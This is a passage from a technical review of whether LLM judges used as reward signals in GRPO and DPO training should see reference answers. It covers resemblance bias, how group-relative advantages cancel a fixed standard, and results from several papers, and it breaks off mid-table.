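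It is hard to say how far answers drift toward the reference in practice. Shi and colleagues ran SFT on the references before training with the judge, so the policy's answers probably leaned toward the references from the start. They didn't report whether the later training brought the answers any closer.

### Earning reward without matching the demonstrator

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to distinguish answering well from imitating a demonstrator. In its setting, a learner sees questions, each with one good answer from a demonstrator. There may be a vast number of other good answers that the learner never sees. It succeeds if it answers new questions about as well as the demonstrator, even if its answers are different.

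Their extreme case has infinitely many questions, and every answer to every question is correct. The learner then earns full reward without seeing any examples, but no number of examples would let it reproduce the demonstrator's particular choices on questions it hasn't seen. In the noise-and-bias model, this is a group with q = 0. A judge with resemblance bias would still rank the answers in such a group, and training on that ranking would teach only a difference that doesn't matter.

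Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximizing likelihood, the method behind SFT, can fail. For example, every question might have two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis, only 0 is ever correct. Under another, both are always correct. If the first hypothesis is true, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both hypotheses. A model trained only to maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations may therefore wrongly answer 1 on an unfamiliar question. More examples don't solve this if most new questions are still unfamiliar. Maximizing likelihood does work when the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known set, but they argue that this is a stronger assumption than having a small set of hypotheses about which answers are correct.

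Their own learner keeps a weight for each of those hypotheses. It gives the answer whose supporting hypotheses have the most total weight, then sees a demonstration. It discards every hypothesis under which the demonstration would be wrong, and doubles the weight of any under which the demonstration would be right but the learner's answer would be wrong. If the demonstrations are always correct and one of 1,024 hypotheses is true, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, even though nobody tells it when it is wrong. A direct implementation isn't practical for language models, because the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

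This work supports only part of the case for withholding the reference. The learner needs the demonstrations, but it uses them as evidence about which answers are correct and is not rewarded for resembling them. A judge could use a reference the same way, but RefMatch has the judge use it differently.

### Tasks with one good answer and tasks with many

If a mathematics problem has a single correct result, an answer is correct exactly when its result matches the reference's. *VerifyBench* (2025) relies on this in its judge prompt, which tells the judge to compare only the final results and ignore units, symbols and form of expression, so resemblance bias can hardly affect the judgment. But a good answer to a request such as "what should I look for when buying a car?" might share little with the reference.

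In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recent judges on decision tasks, such as predicting the sentence or outcome of a case, and writing tasks, such as drafting an indictment or a defence pleading. Each judge chose between two responses to a legal query in Chinese, with and without a reference answer.

| Judge | Decision, no reference | Decision, with reference | Writing, no reference | Writing, with reference |
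|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.9% | 93.9% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.7% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1% | 89.2% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 81.8% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

The average gain from references is 9.4 points on decision tasks and 0.6 on writing. Huang and colleagues attribute the overall benefit to legal queries usually having more determinate answers than general ones. The drops on writing for Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4o fit the argument for withholding, but each amounts to only about four to seven of the 124 writing pairs.

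The benchmark's design may also favour reference-guided judges. Legal annotators wrote the scoring rubrics partly from the reference answers, and for tasks without a checkable result, those rubrics determined which response counted as better. If a better response differed from the reference, the benchmark could easily have labelled it the worse one.

Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem because their annotators never saw the human-written reference. When Llama-3.1-70B saw it, the model's agreement with the annotators rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming and from 58.5% to 55.3% on open questions. The number of good answers seems to matter, but it doesn't predict the effect of a reference by itself. Agreement rose from 64.1% to 70.3% on generation, which includes requests for poems, and fell from 69.0% to 64.0% on fact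 checking. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, agreement didn't fall on brainstorming. Categories average only about 160 pairs, so differences of a few points could be noise.

These tests can miss resemblance bias. In the noise-and-bias model, accuracy falls only if the bonus for resemblance adds more error than the reference removes, so a drop is a warning sign. With a smaller bonus, accuracy rises, but the bonus still accumulates in training.

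Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of the *HREF* data they used, partly because such tasks are more subjective. Their average gain in judge accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the tasks where resemblance bias should matter most. In their training experiments, references substantially improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, the benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B but still considerable for Llama-3-8B. The researchers suggest that using references well is harder on open-ended tasks and requires a model with more extensive post-training.

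### Would a warning in the prompt be enough?

A defender of references can reply that the wording is the problem. Developers could delete the instructions about similarity and tell the judge that the reference is one good answer among many, that it may contain mistakes and that a better answer should beat it. This change is easy to make and probably improves on RefMatch for open-ended prompts. Whether it is enough depends on how closely judges follow such instructions.

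*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a warning about the reference would work. It tested judges on question-answering tasks in which the reference contradicted their beliefs. The judges were supposed to grade by the reference, but they often followed their own beliefs, and common prompting strategies changed this only a little. This is reassuring in that judges don't match references blindly, but it also suggests that developers have limited control over how much weight a judge gives to a reference, and a warning depends on that control. The paper didn't establish whether the same failures occur outside question answering.

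Weaker judges are also the least able to use a warning. A judge that can't solve a problem can't tell whether an answer that departs from the reference is better or wrong. It may excuse real errors if it takes the warning seriously, and it will penalize better answers if it doesn't. A stronger judge could tell the difference, but it needs the reference less.

Withholding the reference doesn't guarantee an unbiased judge either. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a judge that uses its own answer as the reference performs worse when that answer is wrong, and may penalize correct answers. A judge that isn't given a reference but works out its own answer first could have the same bias.

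Developers can also change what the judge compares, rather than rely on it to follow a warning. In *QUEST* (2026), the judge scores the policy's report and the reference report separately against the same rubric, so a report with a different structure or style can still outscore the reference.

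## Ranking within a group compared with a fixed standard

The arguments for showing and for withholding the reference both concern how the judge orders the answers. A third view starts from the fact that a ranking can show which of four answers is best but not whether any of them is good. A judge can use the reference to decide both, but if it returns only a ranking, the second judgment is not used in training.

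Suppose a policy writes four answers to each of two prompts, and an ideal judge could mark their quality out of 10.

| Position | Quality, poor group | Quality, excellent group | Rank reward | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 9.8 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2.0 | 9.6 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1.5 | 9.3 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0 | −1.34 |

GRPO encourages the best answer in a poor group, worth 2.5, as strongly as the best answer in a good group, worth 9.8. It also discourages the worst answer in the good group, worth 9.0, as strongly as the worst in the poor group, worth 1.0. A judge that sees the reference might notice that the whole poor group falls far short of it, but a ranking can't record this. The reference may improve the order of the answers, but it doesn't give training a fixed standard outside the group.

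Comparing an answer with a reference is still a comparison, but the reference stays the same while the policy improves. Beating it therefore means the same thing at the end of training as at the start, whereas the standard set by three other answers from the same policy changes as the policy improves.

### Why the level disappears

Replacing ranks with scores doesn't bring the level back. Let each answer's reward be r = s + c, where s is specific to the answer and c is the same for the whole group. For the poor group, c might be −6 because every answer is far worse than the reference. Then:

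group mean of r = group mean of s + c

r − group mean of r = (s + c) − (group mean of s + c) = s − group mean of s

Adding the same constant to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes, because the constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean and doesn't affect the standard deviation. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Correct Is Not Enough*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A developer therefore can't mark a group as poor by deducting the same number of points from every answer or by shrinking all the rewards by the same factor.

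This cancellation is useful. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so subtracting their mean removes the prompt's difficulty. Otherwise, a careless answer to an easy prompt could get a higher reward than an excellent answer to a hard one. The drawback is that the baseline moves with the policy. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats the group mean as an estimate of the current policy's expected reward on that prompt. If the policy's typical score rises from 2 to 9, so does the baseline.

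With rank rewards, the mean reward in a group of four is always 1.5. Win rates within a group also have a fixed average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a reward cannot change the group's average reward, although GRPO still trains on it. The paper describes this training as a zero-sum tournament, in which each answer gains only by beating the others.

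A tournament can still improve the policy, because better answers become more frequent if the judge reliably prefers them. But the average reward stays at 1.5, so a developer can't use it to tell whether training is working. Training also doesn't always increase a single quantity. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the policy could cycle through those answers indefinitely without getting better.

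Ranking also can't penalize a flaw that all the answers share. If all four answers to a medical question omit the same warning, one of them still ranks first. A judge that sees the reference may detect the omission, but reordering the answers can't penalize it.

### When a fixed standard affects the update

The simplest way to use the reference as a standard is to give an answer 1 point for beating it and 0 for losing to it. The table shows the resulting advantages, not divided by the standard deviation.

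| Result | Rewards | Baseline: group mean | Baseline: fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four lose | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 each | −0.5 each |
| One wins | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| All four win | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each |

The reference affects training in every group if the baseline is fixed, but if the baseline is the group mean, it affects training only when some answers beat the reference and others don't.

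The −0.5 is of limited use, however, because it discourages all four answers without indicating what the policy should write instead. When a reward depends only on the answer itself, a constant baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, at least before clipping. If the policy never beats the reference on some prompt, the effects of the −0.5 cancel out on average over many groups and add only noise. This is also why GRPO can subtract the group mean to reduce noise without changing the average direction.

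Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, tried fixed baselines on mathematics problems, where a program checks each final result. Replacing GRPO's group mean with 0.5 significantly reduced performance, and accuracy declined late in training. A fixed baseline of 1 caused similar problems in their own method.

A milder option is to rank the reference as a fifth candidate without training on its text. First place earns 4 points and last place earns 0, so each answer gets one point for every candidate it beats, including the reference. If the reference comes first, the policy's four answers earn 3, 2, 1 and 0. If it comes last, they earn 4, 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting the mean of those four rewards makes the two cases identical again. But if the mean includes the reference's own points, the baseline is 2 in both cases. The advantages before division are then 1, 0, −1 and −2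 when the reference comes first, and 2, 1, 0 and −1 when it comes last.

Developers can also apply the standard after GRPO has computed the advantages. They could skip the excellent group in the first table, where the judge's biases may affect the ranking more than the small differences in quality do, or multiply its advantages by 0.2. Either choice changes how much the policy learns from the group, but not which of its answers training favours. The weight has to be applied to the advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would cancel a weight on the rewards.

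A fixed standard can also affect comparisons within a group, though less obviously, if the reward multiplies it by something that differs between answers. Han and colleagues' method, TraceLift, trains a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model uses to produce the final answer. The "uplift" from each piece of reasoning is the second model's success rate with that reasoning minus its success rate without any. The rate without reasoning is a fixed standard for each problem. Part of the reward is the uplift multiplied by a score for the quality of the reasoning.

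Two pieces of reasoning might each lead the second model to success half the time but have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. If the model succeeds 30% of the time without help, multiplying each score by the change in success rate gives 0.18 and 0.10, so the better-written reasoning earns more. If it succeeds 70% of the time without help, both pieces do harm. The products are then −0.18 and −0.10, so comparing with this fixed standard reverses the ranking.

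Another of Han and colleagues' lemmas shows that this fails when every answer in a group gets the same quality score. The standard then cancels again, and only the success rates determine the order. This nearly happened when they used an ordinary language model to score quality, since it gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. Average accuracy on code tasks was 51.54% with this judge and 54.89% with a scorer trained to tell good reasoning from subtly flawed versions.

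Finally, developers can keep the standard out of the update and use it only to monitor progress, for example by counting how often the policy's answers beat the references on held-out prompts. This wouldn't improve individual updates, but it would show whether the policy is getting better, which ranking its answers against each other does not.

Storing older answers doesn't by itself provide a fixed standard. *RankBuffer* uses its stored answers, which it calls "anchors", to order the new ones, but the reward still depends on an answer's position in the current group. Four answers that all rank above the stored ones would get the same rank rewards as four that all rank below them. The stored ranking also changes as training adds and removes answers.

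### The case for ranks alone

If the level disappears anyway, a developer might discard the scores and keep only their order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *GOPO* when the rewards come from a reward model, a model trained to score answers using pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. This training teaches the model which answer is better, but the size of the gap between two scores may mean little. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) gives the best answer an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them, so the advantages in a group of four are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

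Choi and colleagues trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GOPO and with GRPO, using groups of eight and the same reward models for both. GPT-5 compared the two policies' outputs at matching points in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summarization and 46% to 59% on general conversation. It also reached GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half the training steps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate on summarization was close to even at the end of training, at 49% to 54%.

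Some of the extra speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and about 1.71 under GOPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO makes larger updates and moves the policy away from its starting point faster. Comparing the two methods with equally large advantages would show more clearly how much the ranking itself contributes.

These results suggest that training doesn't need the spacing between scores. They don't show that it doesn't need a fixed standard, because GRPO, the method GOPO was compared with, also discards the scores' absolute level. Choi and colleagues monitored training with the reward model's average score, which neither method uses as a fixed standard in its updates. This is a weak check because both policies were optimized against the same reward model.

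### Combining ranks with correctness

Niu and colleagues combine the two jobs in one reward. Their main concern is the data wasted on unanimous groups. In their GRPO runs, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% late in training. Their hybrid reward adds a small bonus for rank:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(number of ranks / rank − 1)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and rank 1 is the best. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.1 and can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one. The method also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and prioritizes shorter correct answers over much longer ones.

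When all four answers in a group are correct, correctness adds 1 to every reward and cancels out, so the advantages are the same as in a group where all four are wrong. Niu and colleagues address this by afterwards capping a wrong answer's advantage at 0.001 and preventing a correct answer's from falling below −0.001. The table applies their formula to groups of four, with GRPO's usual division.

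| Group | Rewards | Advantages | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0.100, 0.076, 0.032, 0 | 1.23, 0.63, −0.51, −1.35 | 0.001, 0.001, −0.51, −1.35 |
| Two correct | 1.100, 1.076, 0.032, 0 | 1.02, 0.98, −0.97, −1.03 | No change |
| All correct | 1.100, 1.076, 1.032, 1 | 1.23, 0.63, −0.51, −1.35 | 1.23, 0.63, −0.001, −0.001 |

With the cap, training discourages the worst wrong answers and encourages the best correct ones, but it doesn't encourage any wrong answer or discourage any correct one. GRPO's subtraction of the mean doesn't remove the level, because the cap is applied to the advantages afterwards.

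On eight mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% after training with GRPO and 65.9% with the hybrid reward. It averaged 64.1% with a reward that used only ranks, where correctness still determined which answers ranked higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% with GRPO, 55.5% with the rank-only reward and 55.4% with the hybrid reward. Reference answers can therefore help by improving the ranking, even if they add nothing else to the reward.

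The judge's ranking of answers by quality contributed less than these gains suggest. In a separate test on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the full method averaged 38.0%. When Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered them at random, the average was 37.5%. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on how the judge ranked answers within the correct group or within the wrong group.

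The benefit also disappeared in larger groups. With eight answers per prompt, the method scored 55.3% and GRPO scored 54.3%, but with 16 both scored 55.4%. This is probably because larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all its answers are correct in 43% of groups of eight but only 19% of groups of 16.

No program can check whether open-ended writing is correct, so Niu and colleagues used only ranks for it. Converting the scores of two existing reward models into ranks raised a small model's result on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, from 72.88 to 73.64 with one and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. With their own ranking reward model, which takes four answers together and puts them in order, the result was 81.33. But they trained that reward model on ranked answers from models of different sizes, and the two existing reward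 models weren't trained on this data. The larger gain may come as much from the data as from judging answers together.

Han and colleagues' results also support keeping a correctness check. When they removed the direct reward for passing the tests and kept only the product of quality and uplift, average accuracy on code tasks fell from 54.89% to 52.69%. Reasoning can raise the second model's chance of success even if the program that model writes still fails.

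### Putting the gold answer into the group

If the policy can't solve a problem, ranking can identify the least bad attempt but can't supply a solution. Wu and Liu (2025), in *GCPO*, supply one directly. When every answer in a group fails, they replace one of them with a gold answer and give it a reward of 1, while the others keep 0. In a group of n answers, the advantages are then:

gold answer: √(n − 1)

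each failed answer: −1 / √(n − 1)

For a group of four, these are 1.73 and −0.58. For the groups of 16 in Wu and Liu's experiments, they are 3.87 and −0.26. (Their printed formula subtracts the group's maximum instead of its mean, which would give the gold answer an advantage of zero, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The group now contains a success and several failures, so training has a signal again. Training on it raises the probability of the gold answer's own text, as SFT does. The coefficient on that text is 1 in SFT and starts at 3.87 here, before GCPO's other adjustments. Wu and Liu had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write the gold answers with full reasoning, and their stated aim is for the smaller model to imitate R1's way of solving problems.

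Unlike SFT, GCPO imitates the reference only on prompts where every attempt by the policy failed, and it also discourages the failed attempts. This makes the risk of copying much easier to accept in mathematics, where a wrong result is clearly worse than the gold answer. In open-ended tasks, an answer can lose to the reference and still be good, so a rule that inserted the reference whenever all the answers lost to it could teach the policy to imitate the reference instead of giving good alternative answers.

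Wu and Liu compared GCPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 26.25% before training, 30.37% after DAPO and 36.95% after GCPO. Besides using gold answers, GCPO compares the new policy's probabilities with the old one's over whole answers instead of single tokens. DAPO with this whole-answer comparison scored 32.55%, so the gold answers account for at most about 4.4 points of GCPO's 6.6-point lead over DAPO.

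One of the six benchmarks, a set of SAT questions, seems to have only 32 items, since every score on it is a multiple of 1/32. Without it, the gap between GCPO and the adjusted DAPO is about 4.7 points. But when GCPO used the token-level version, it averaged 31.9% on the other five benchmarks, below ordinary DAPO's 33.9%. The benefit of gold answers therefore depended on how the algorithm handled text that the policy hadn't written. Wu and Liu didn't compare GCPO with plain SFT on the same gold answers, a comparison that would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything.

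### When a pass mark becomes a ceiling

A fixed standard is most useful for decisions about a whole group or training run. It can show that a policy has stopped improving, that every answer shares a serious fault, or that the answers are already so good that ranking them isn't worth the risk of bias. It helps a judge choose between two answers in the same group only if they score differently against it.

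A pass mark separates answers best when the policy is about as good as the reference. If each answer has a 50% chance of beating the reference, 87.5% of groups of four contain both wins and losses. At 10% or 90%, about 34% do, and at 2%, fewer than 8% do. An expert's answer may therefore be useless as a pass mark for training a weak policy, and a mediocre answer soon becomes useless for training a strong one.

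The second problem can turn the reference into a ceiling. If an answer earns full reward for matching the reference, a better answer earns no more. Suppose the reference is worth 8 out of 10 and the four answers in a group are worth 8, 8.5, 9 and 10. All four earn 1 point, so their advantages are zero when the baseline is the group mean. A fixed baseline of 0.5 would encourage all four equally, so it wouldn't favour the best one either. Developers can raise the ceiling by replacing the reference with better answers as the policy improves, but someone has to find those answers and confirm that they are better.

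Adding a pass bonus to a rank reward removes the ceiling, because the ranking still separates the answers after all of them pass. It also brings back the problem of ranking near-equal answers, where even a slight bias toward answers that resemble the reference can decide the order. Ranking answers above the reference makes sense only if the judge can recognize when an answer is better than the reference. A judge with the reference in its prompt may be bad at this, so developers could have one judge rank the answers without the reference and another use the reference to check whether any of them pass.

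## Experiments that train models with and without reference answers

A reference can make a judge's ranking more accurate. Shi and colleagues tested whether more accurate rankings also lead to a better policy after training. They took two of their judging prompts, the reference-free one and RefEval, and used each to train the same two models.

### Copying the references, then judging with them

One model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The other was Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on a public dataset. The training prompts were the 60,000 instructions in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of varied requests, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer for each. Training had two stages:

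- SFT. The model learned to reproduce the references.
- DPO. The model wrote five answers to each instruction, and a judge compared them in pairs, which took ten comparisons. The answers with the best and worst average results became a training pair, and the researchers discarded the other three.

The judge in the second stage was the model itself, as it stood after SFT.

DPO learns from a pair by widening the margin between the two answers:

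margin = log(P(best) / Q(best)) − log(P(worst) / Q(worst))

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and Q is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair gets the same weight, whether the best answer is slightly better than the worst or far better. Like a rank reward, DPO therefore ignores how good the answers are and how far apart they are.

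Resemblance bias still had less opportunity to build up in this experiment than it would under GRPO. All five answers came from the model before DPO began. Under GRPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training, so it has many more chances to learn what the judge ranks highly.

Shi and colleagues tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a strong model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. AlpacaEval's score also corrects for the grader's preference for long answers. Besides the two judges, they tried three other rewards for the DPO stage. ROUGE counts the words and word pairs that an answer shares with the reference. BERTScore compares a language model's internal representations of the words in the two texts, so it can recognize synonyms. ArmoRM, a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data, doesn't use the reference.

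| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with the reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with the reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
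| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The reference-guided judge produced a better model than the reference-free judge in all four columns. The gains on AlpacaEval, 5.6 and 4.9 points, are far larger than the reported margins of error of about 0.7. On Arena-Hard the margins are between two and three points, so Llama's gain of 4.9 is fairly convincing, but Qwen's gain of 2.3 could be noise. These margins don't include the variation between training runs, and each row seems to come from a single run.

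Most of the improvement from DPO didn't require a reference in the judge's prompt. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised Llama's score over SFT by 13.6 points with the reference-free judge and by 19.2 with the reference-guided judge. Across the four columns, the gain with the reference-free judge was 70% to 87% of the gain with the reference-guided judge.

ArmoRM did about as well as the reference-guided judge on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. With a reference, a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special training as a judge therefore matched a purpose-built reward model. This is useful for a developer who has references but no preference data. It doesn't show that a developer with a good reward model would gain from references, because the experiment didn't include training with a strong judge that saw the reference.

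### Better answers or closer copies?

The reference-guided judge probably did more than reward shared wording. If that were all it did, it should have done about as well as ROUGE, but it beat both similarity measures by at least 14 points on AlpacaEval and at least 5.7 on Arena-Hard. It could still have rewarded subtler resemblance, such as DeepSeek-V3's tone or way of structuring an answer, which neither measure captures well.

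With the RefMatch prompt, the judge decides only which answer is more similar to the reference. Shi and colleagues report RefMatch's accuracy as a judge but no training run with it. If a model trained with RefMatch had been as good as the one trained with RefEval, resemblance to the reference would look like a sufficient explanation for the gains.

Rewarding only overlap with DeepSeek-V3's answers can improve a model considerably, at least by these benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the similarity measures raised the models' scores by 8 to 11 points over SFT. Llama scored 52.1 when trained with ROUGE, which is within the margin of error of its 53.8 with the reference-free judge.

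The quality of the references probably explains this. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, well above every model in the table. When the references are that much better than the policy's answers, moving closer to them usually means improving, so the benchmarks can't separate resemblance from improvement. Resemblance bias should start to do harm once a model catches up with its references, but neither model came close to that point.

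Even in the reference-free runs, the judge had already been through two passes of SFT on the references, so it may well have preferred answers like DeepSeek-V3's without seeing one in its prompt. The experiment therefore measures the effect of showing references to a judge already trained on them. A judge that had never been trained on them might gain more from seeing them, and might also pick up a stronger bias, but this comparison doesn't test either possibility.

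Language models did all the grading, GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. If these graders give higher scores to DeepSeek-V3's stylistic habits, a policy could gain points by adopting them without becoming more useful to people. Human graders would be a better check, particularly if they didn't know which model had written the references.

### Training with weaker references

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

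| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references, AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3 references, Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini references, AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini references, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| DPO, reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| DPO, reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the final model was 28.7 points worse with the weaker references. It was already 25.2 points worse after SFT, so most of the gap came from copying mediocre answers rather than from judging with them. This is a reason to use a doubtful reference in the judge's prompt instead of training on its text.

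The Arena-Hard results are harder to interpret. Showing the judge the weaker references added 16.6 points, over three times what the better references added. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that guidance from a reference helps no matter who wrote the reference. But much of the gap exists because the reference-free run improved on SFT by only 1.0 point, while the same method gained 11.6 points in the experiment with DeepSeek-V3's references. One unlucky training run could explain the smaller gain.

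Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o, which graded Arena-Hard, gives higher scores to answers in the style of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. But AlpacaEval's grader is also an OpenAI model, and the weaker references added only 1.8 points there.

The type of task doesn't fully explain the difference either. When GPT-4o sorted the benchmark instructions by type, Arena-Hard had more coding and mathematics, and AlpacaEval had more open-ended requests. References had helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, so they should help more on Arena-Hard. This held for GPT-4o-mini's references, but with DeepSeek-V3's, both models gained more on AlpacaEval.

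### GRPO with a judge that knows the answer

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method closer to the one at issue. The method, RLLM, trains the policy with GRPO and uses a reasoning language model as the judge. The judge can be pointwise, pairwise or listwise, with or without a reference answer. The pairwise judge compares every pair in both orders, which takes 56 judgments for eight answers. A version that needs fewer judgments picks one of the policy's answers at random and compares the other seven with it, also in both orders, which takes 14.

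The listwise judge with a reference in its prompt is almost the same as a group-rank judge that sees the reference. It returns scores instead of an order, but a developer could easily convert one to the other.

The mathematics experiments, which do compare training with and without references, use pointwise judges. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 problems whose results a simple program can't reliably check. The judges were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-32B, and two versions of Qwen3-32B trained to judge this policy's answers, one with references and one without. The mathematics column averages scores on five competition benchmarks. Before training, the policy scored 35.20 on these benchmarks and 15.57 on physics problems, which its training didn't include.

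| Judge | Mathematics, no reference | Mathematics, with reference | Physics, no reference | Physics, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.84 | 40.70 | 17.84 | 16.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88 | 41.16 | 16.48 | 18.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.41 | 43.24 | 18.75 | 19.36 |

Seeing the reference barely changed the mathematics results when the judge was large. The smallest judge seems to have benefited, but most of its gain comes from one benchmark, HMMT24, where the policy's score rose from 26.70 to 33.30. Many of the HMMT24 scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 30, which suggests that the policy tried each of 30 problems once, instead of 16 times as on the other benchmarks. Without HMMT24, the average gains from the reference are 0.7, 0.0 and 0.6 points for the three judges.

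Changing the judge mattered much more than whether it saw references. Without any references, replacing the smallest judge with the trained one raised the mathematics average by 4.6 points. The result was similar when the policy trained on problems that a program can check easily, where training with the trained judges gave averages of about 41 with or without references.

A 32-billion-parameter judge can probably solve many of the problems that are hard for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, which would make a supplied answer redundant. The references may also have helped the reference-free judge indirectly. Aggarwal and colleagues trained it on 18,774 answers that a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had labelled correct or incorrect. If GPT-OSS-120B used the reference answers to assign those labels, the judge had learned from the references before it was used to train the policy.

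These results provide little evidence about resemblance bias, which hardly matters when each problem has one correct result. The same comparison on open-ended writing could turn out quite differently.

A limited search found no GRPO experiment that trains the same policy twice, once with a listwise judge that sees the reference answer and once with the same judge without it, though one may exist. The evidence here comes from similar experiments. Shi and colleagues compared whole groups of answers but trained with DPO, while Aggarwal and colleagues trained with GRPO but judged each answer separately.

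### Three verifiers with the same references

In another part of the paper, every judge sees the reference, and the results differ greatly. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection, a training set of about 249,000 university-level problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and sets. A verifier has to recognize the same correct answer in many forms, for example with the imaginary unit written before or after a variable.

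The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO with three verifiers, each of which compared the policy's final answer with the reference. The verifiers were math-verify, a rule-based program; general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for this kind of comparison; and GPT-OSS-120B. They also trained the same model on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. Scores are averaged over several benchmarks, and before training, the model averaged 13.31.

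| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Score after Principia training | Score after DeepScaleR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 5.95% | 16.30 | 28.67 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 9.54 | 29.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 31.80 | 30.45 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers, but training with general-verifier on complex answers made the policy worse, even though this verifier agreed with humans more than 80% of the time. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 12.5% to 0.42%.

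The figure for math-verify is misleadingly low. The human labels cover 168 cases that Aggarwal and colleagues chose because math-verify and the model o3 disagreed about them, and o3 was usually right. Math-verify would do far better on ordinary answers, so the table doesn't show that a verifier with 6% accuracy trains models better than one with 83%. The comparison between the two language models is fairer, because the researchers didn't select cases where those two disagreed.

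The kind of error may explain why general-verifier did so much harm. Its precision on the 168 cases was 83%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted were wrong. Applied to the 93 cases that humans had labelled as not equivalent, that comes to about 14 false acceptances, compared with two for GPT-OSS-120B. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at those rates while a policy trains:

share of rewarded answers that are wrong = (w × f) / (w × f + c × a)

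Here w and c are the shares of the policy's answers that are wrong and correct, f is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, and a is the rate at which it accepts correct ones.

| Policy's accuracy | Wrong among rewarded, general-verifier | Wrong among rewarded, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
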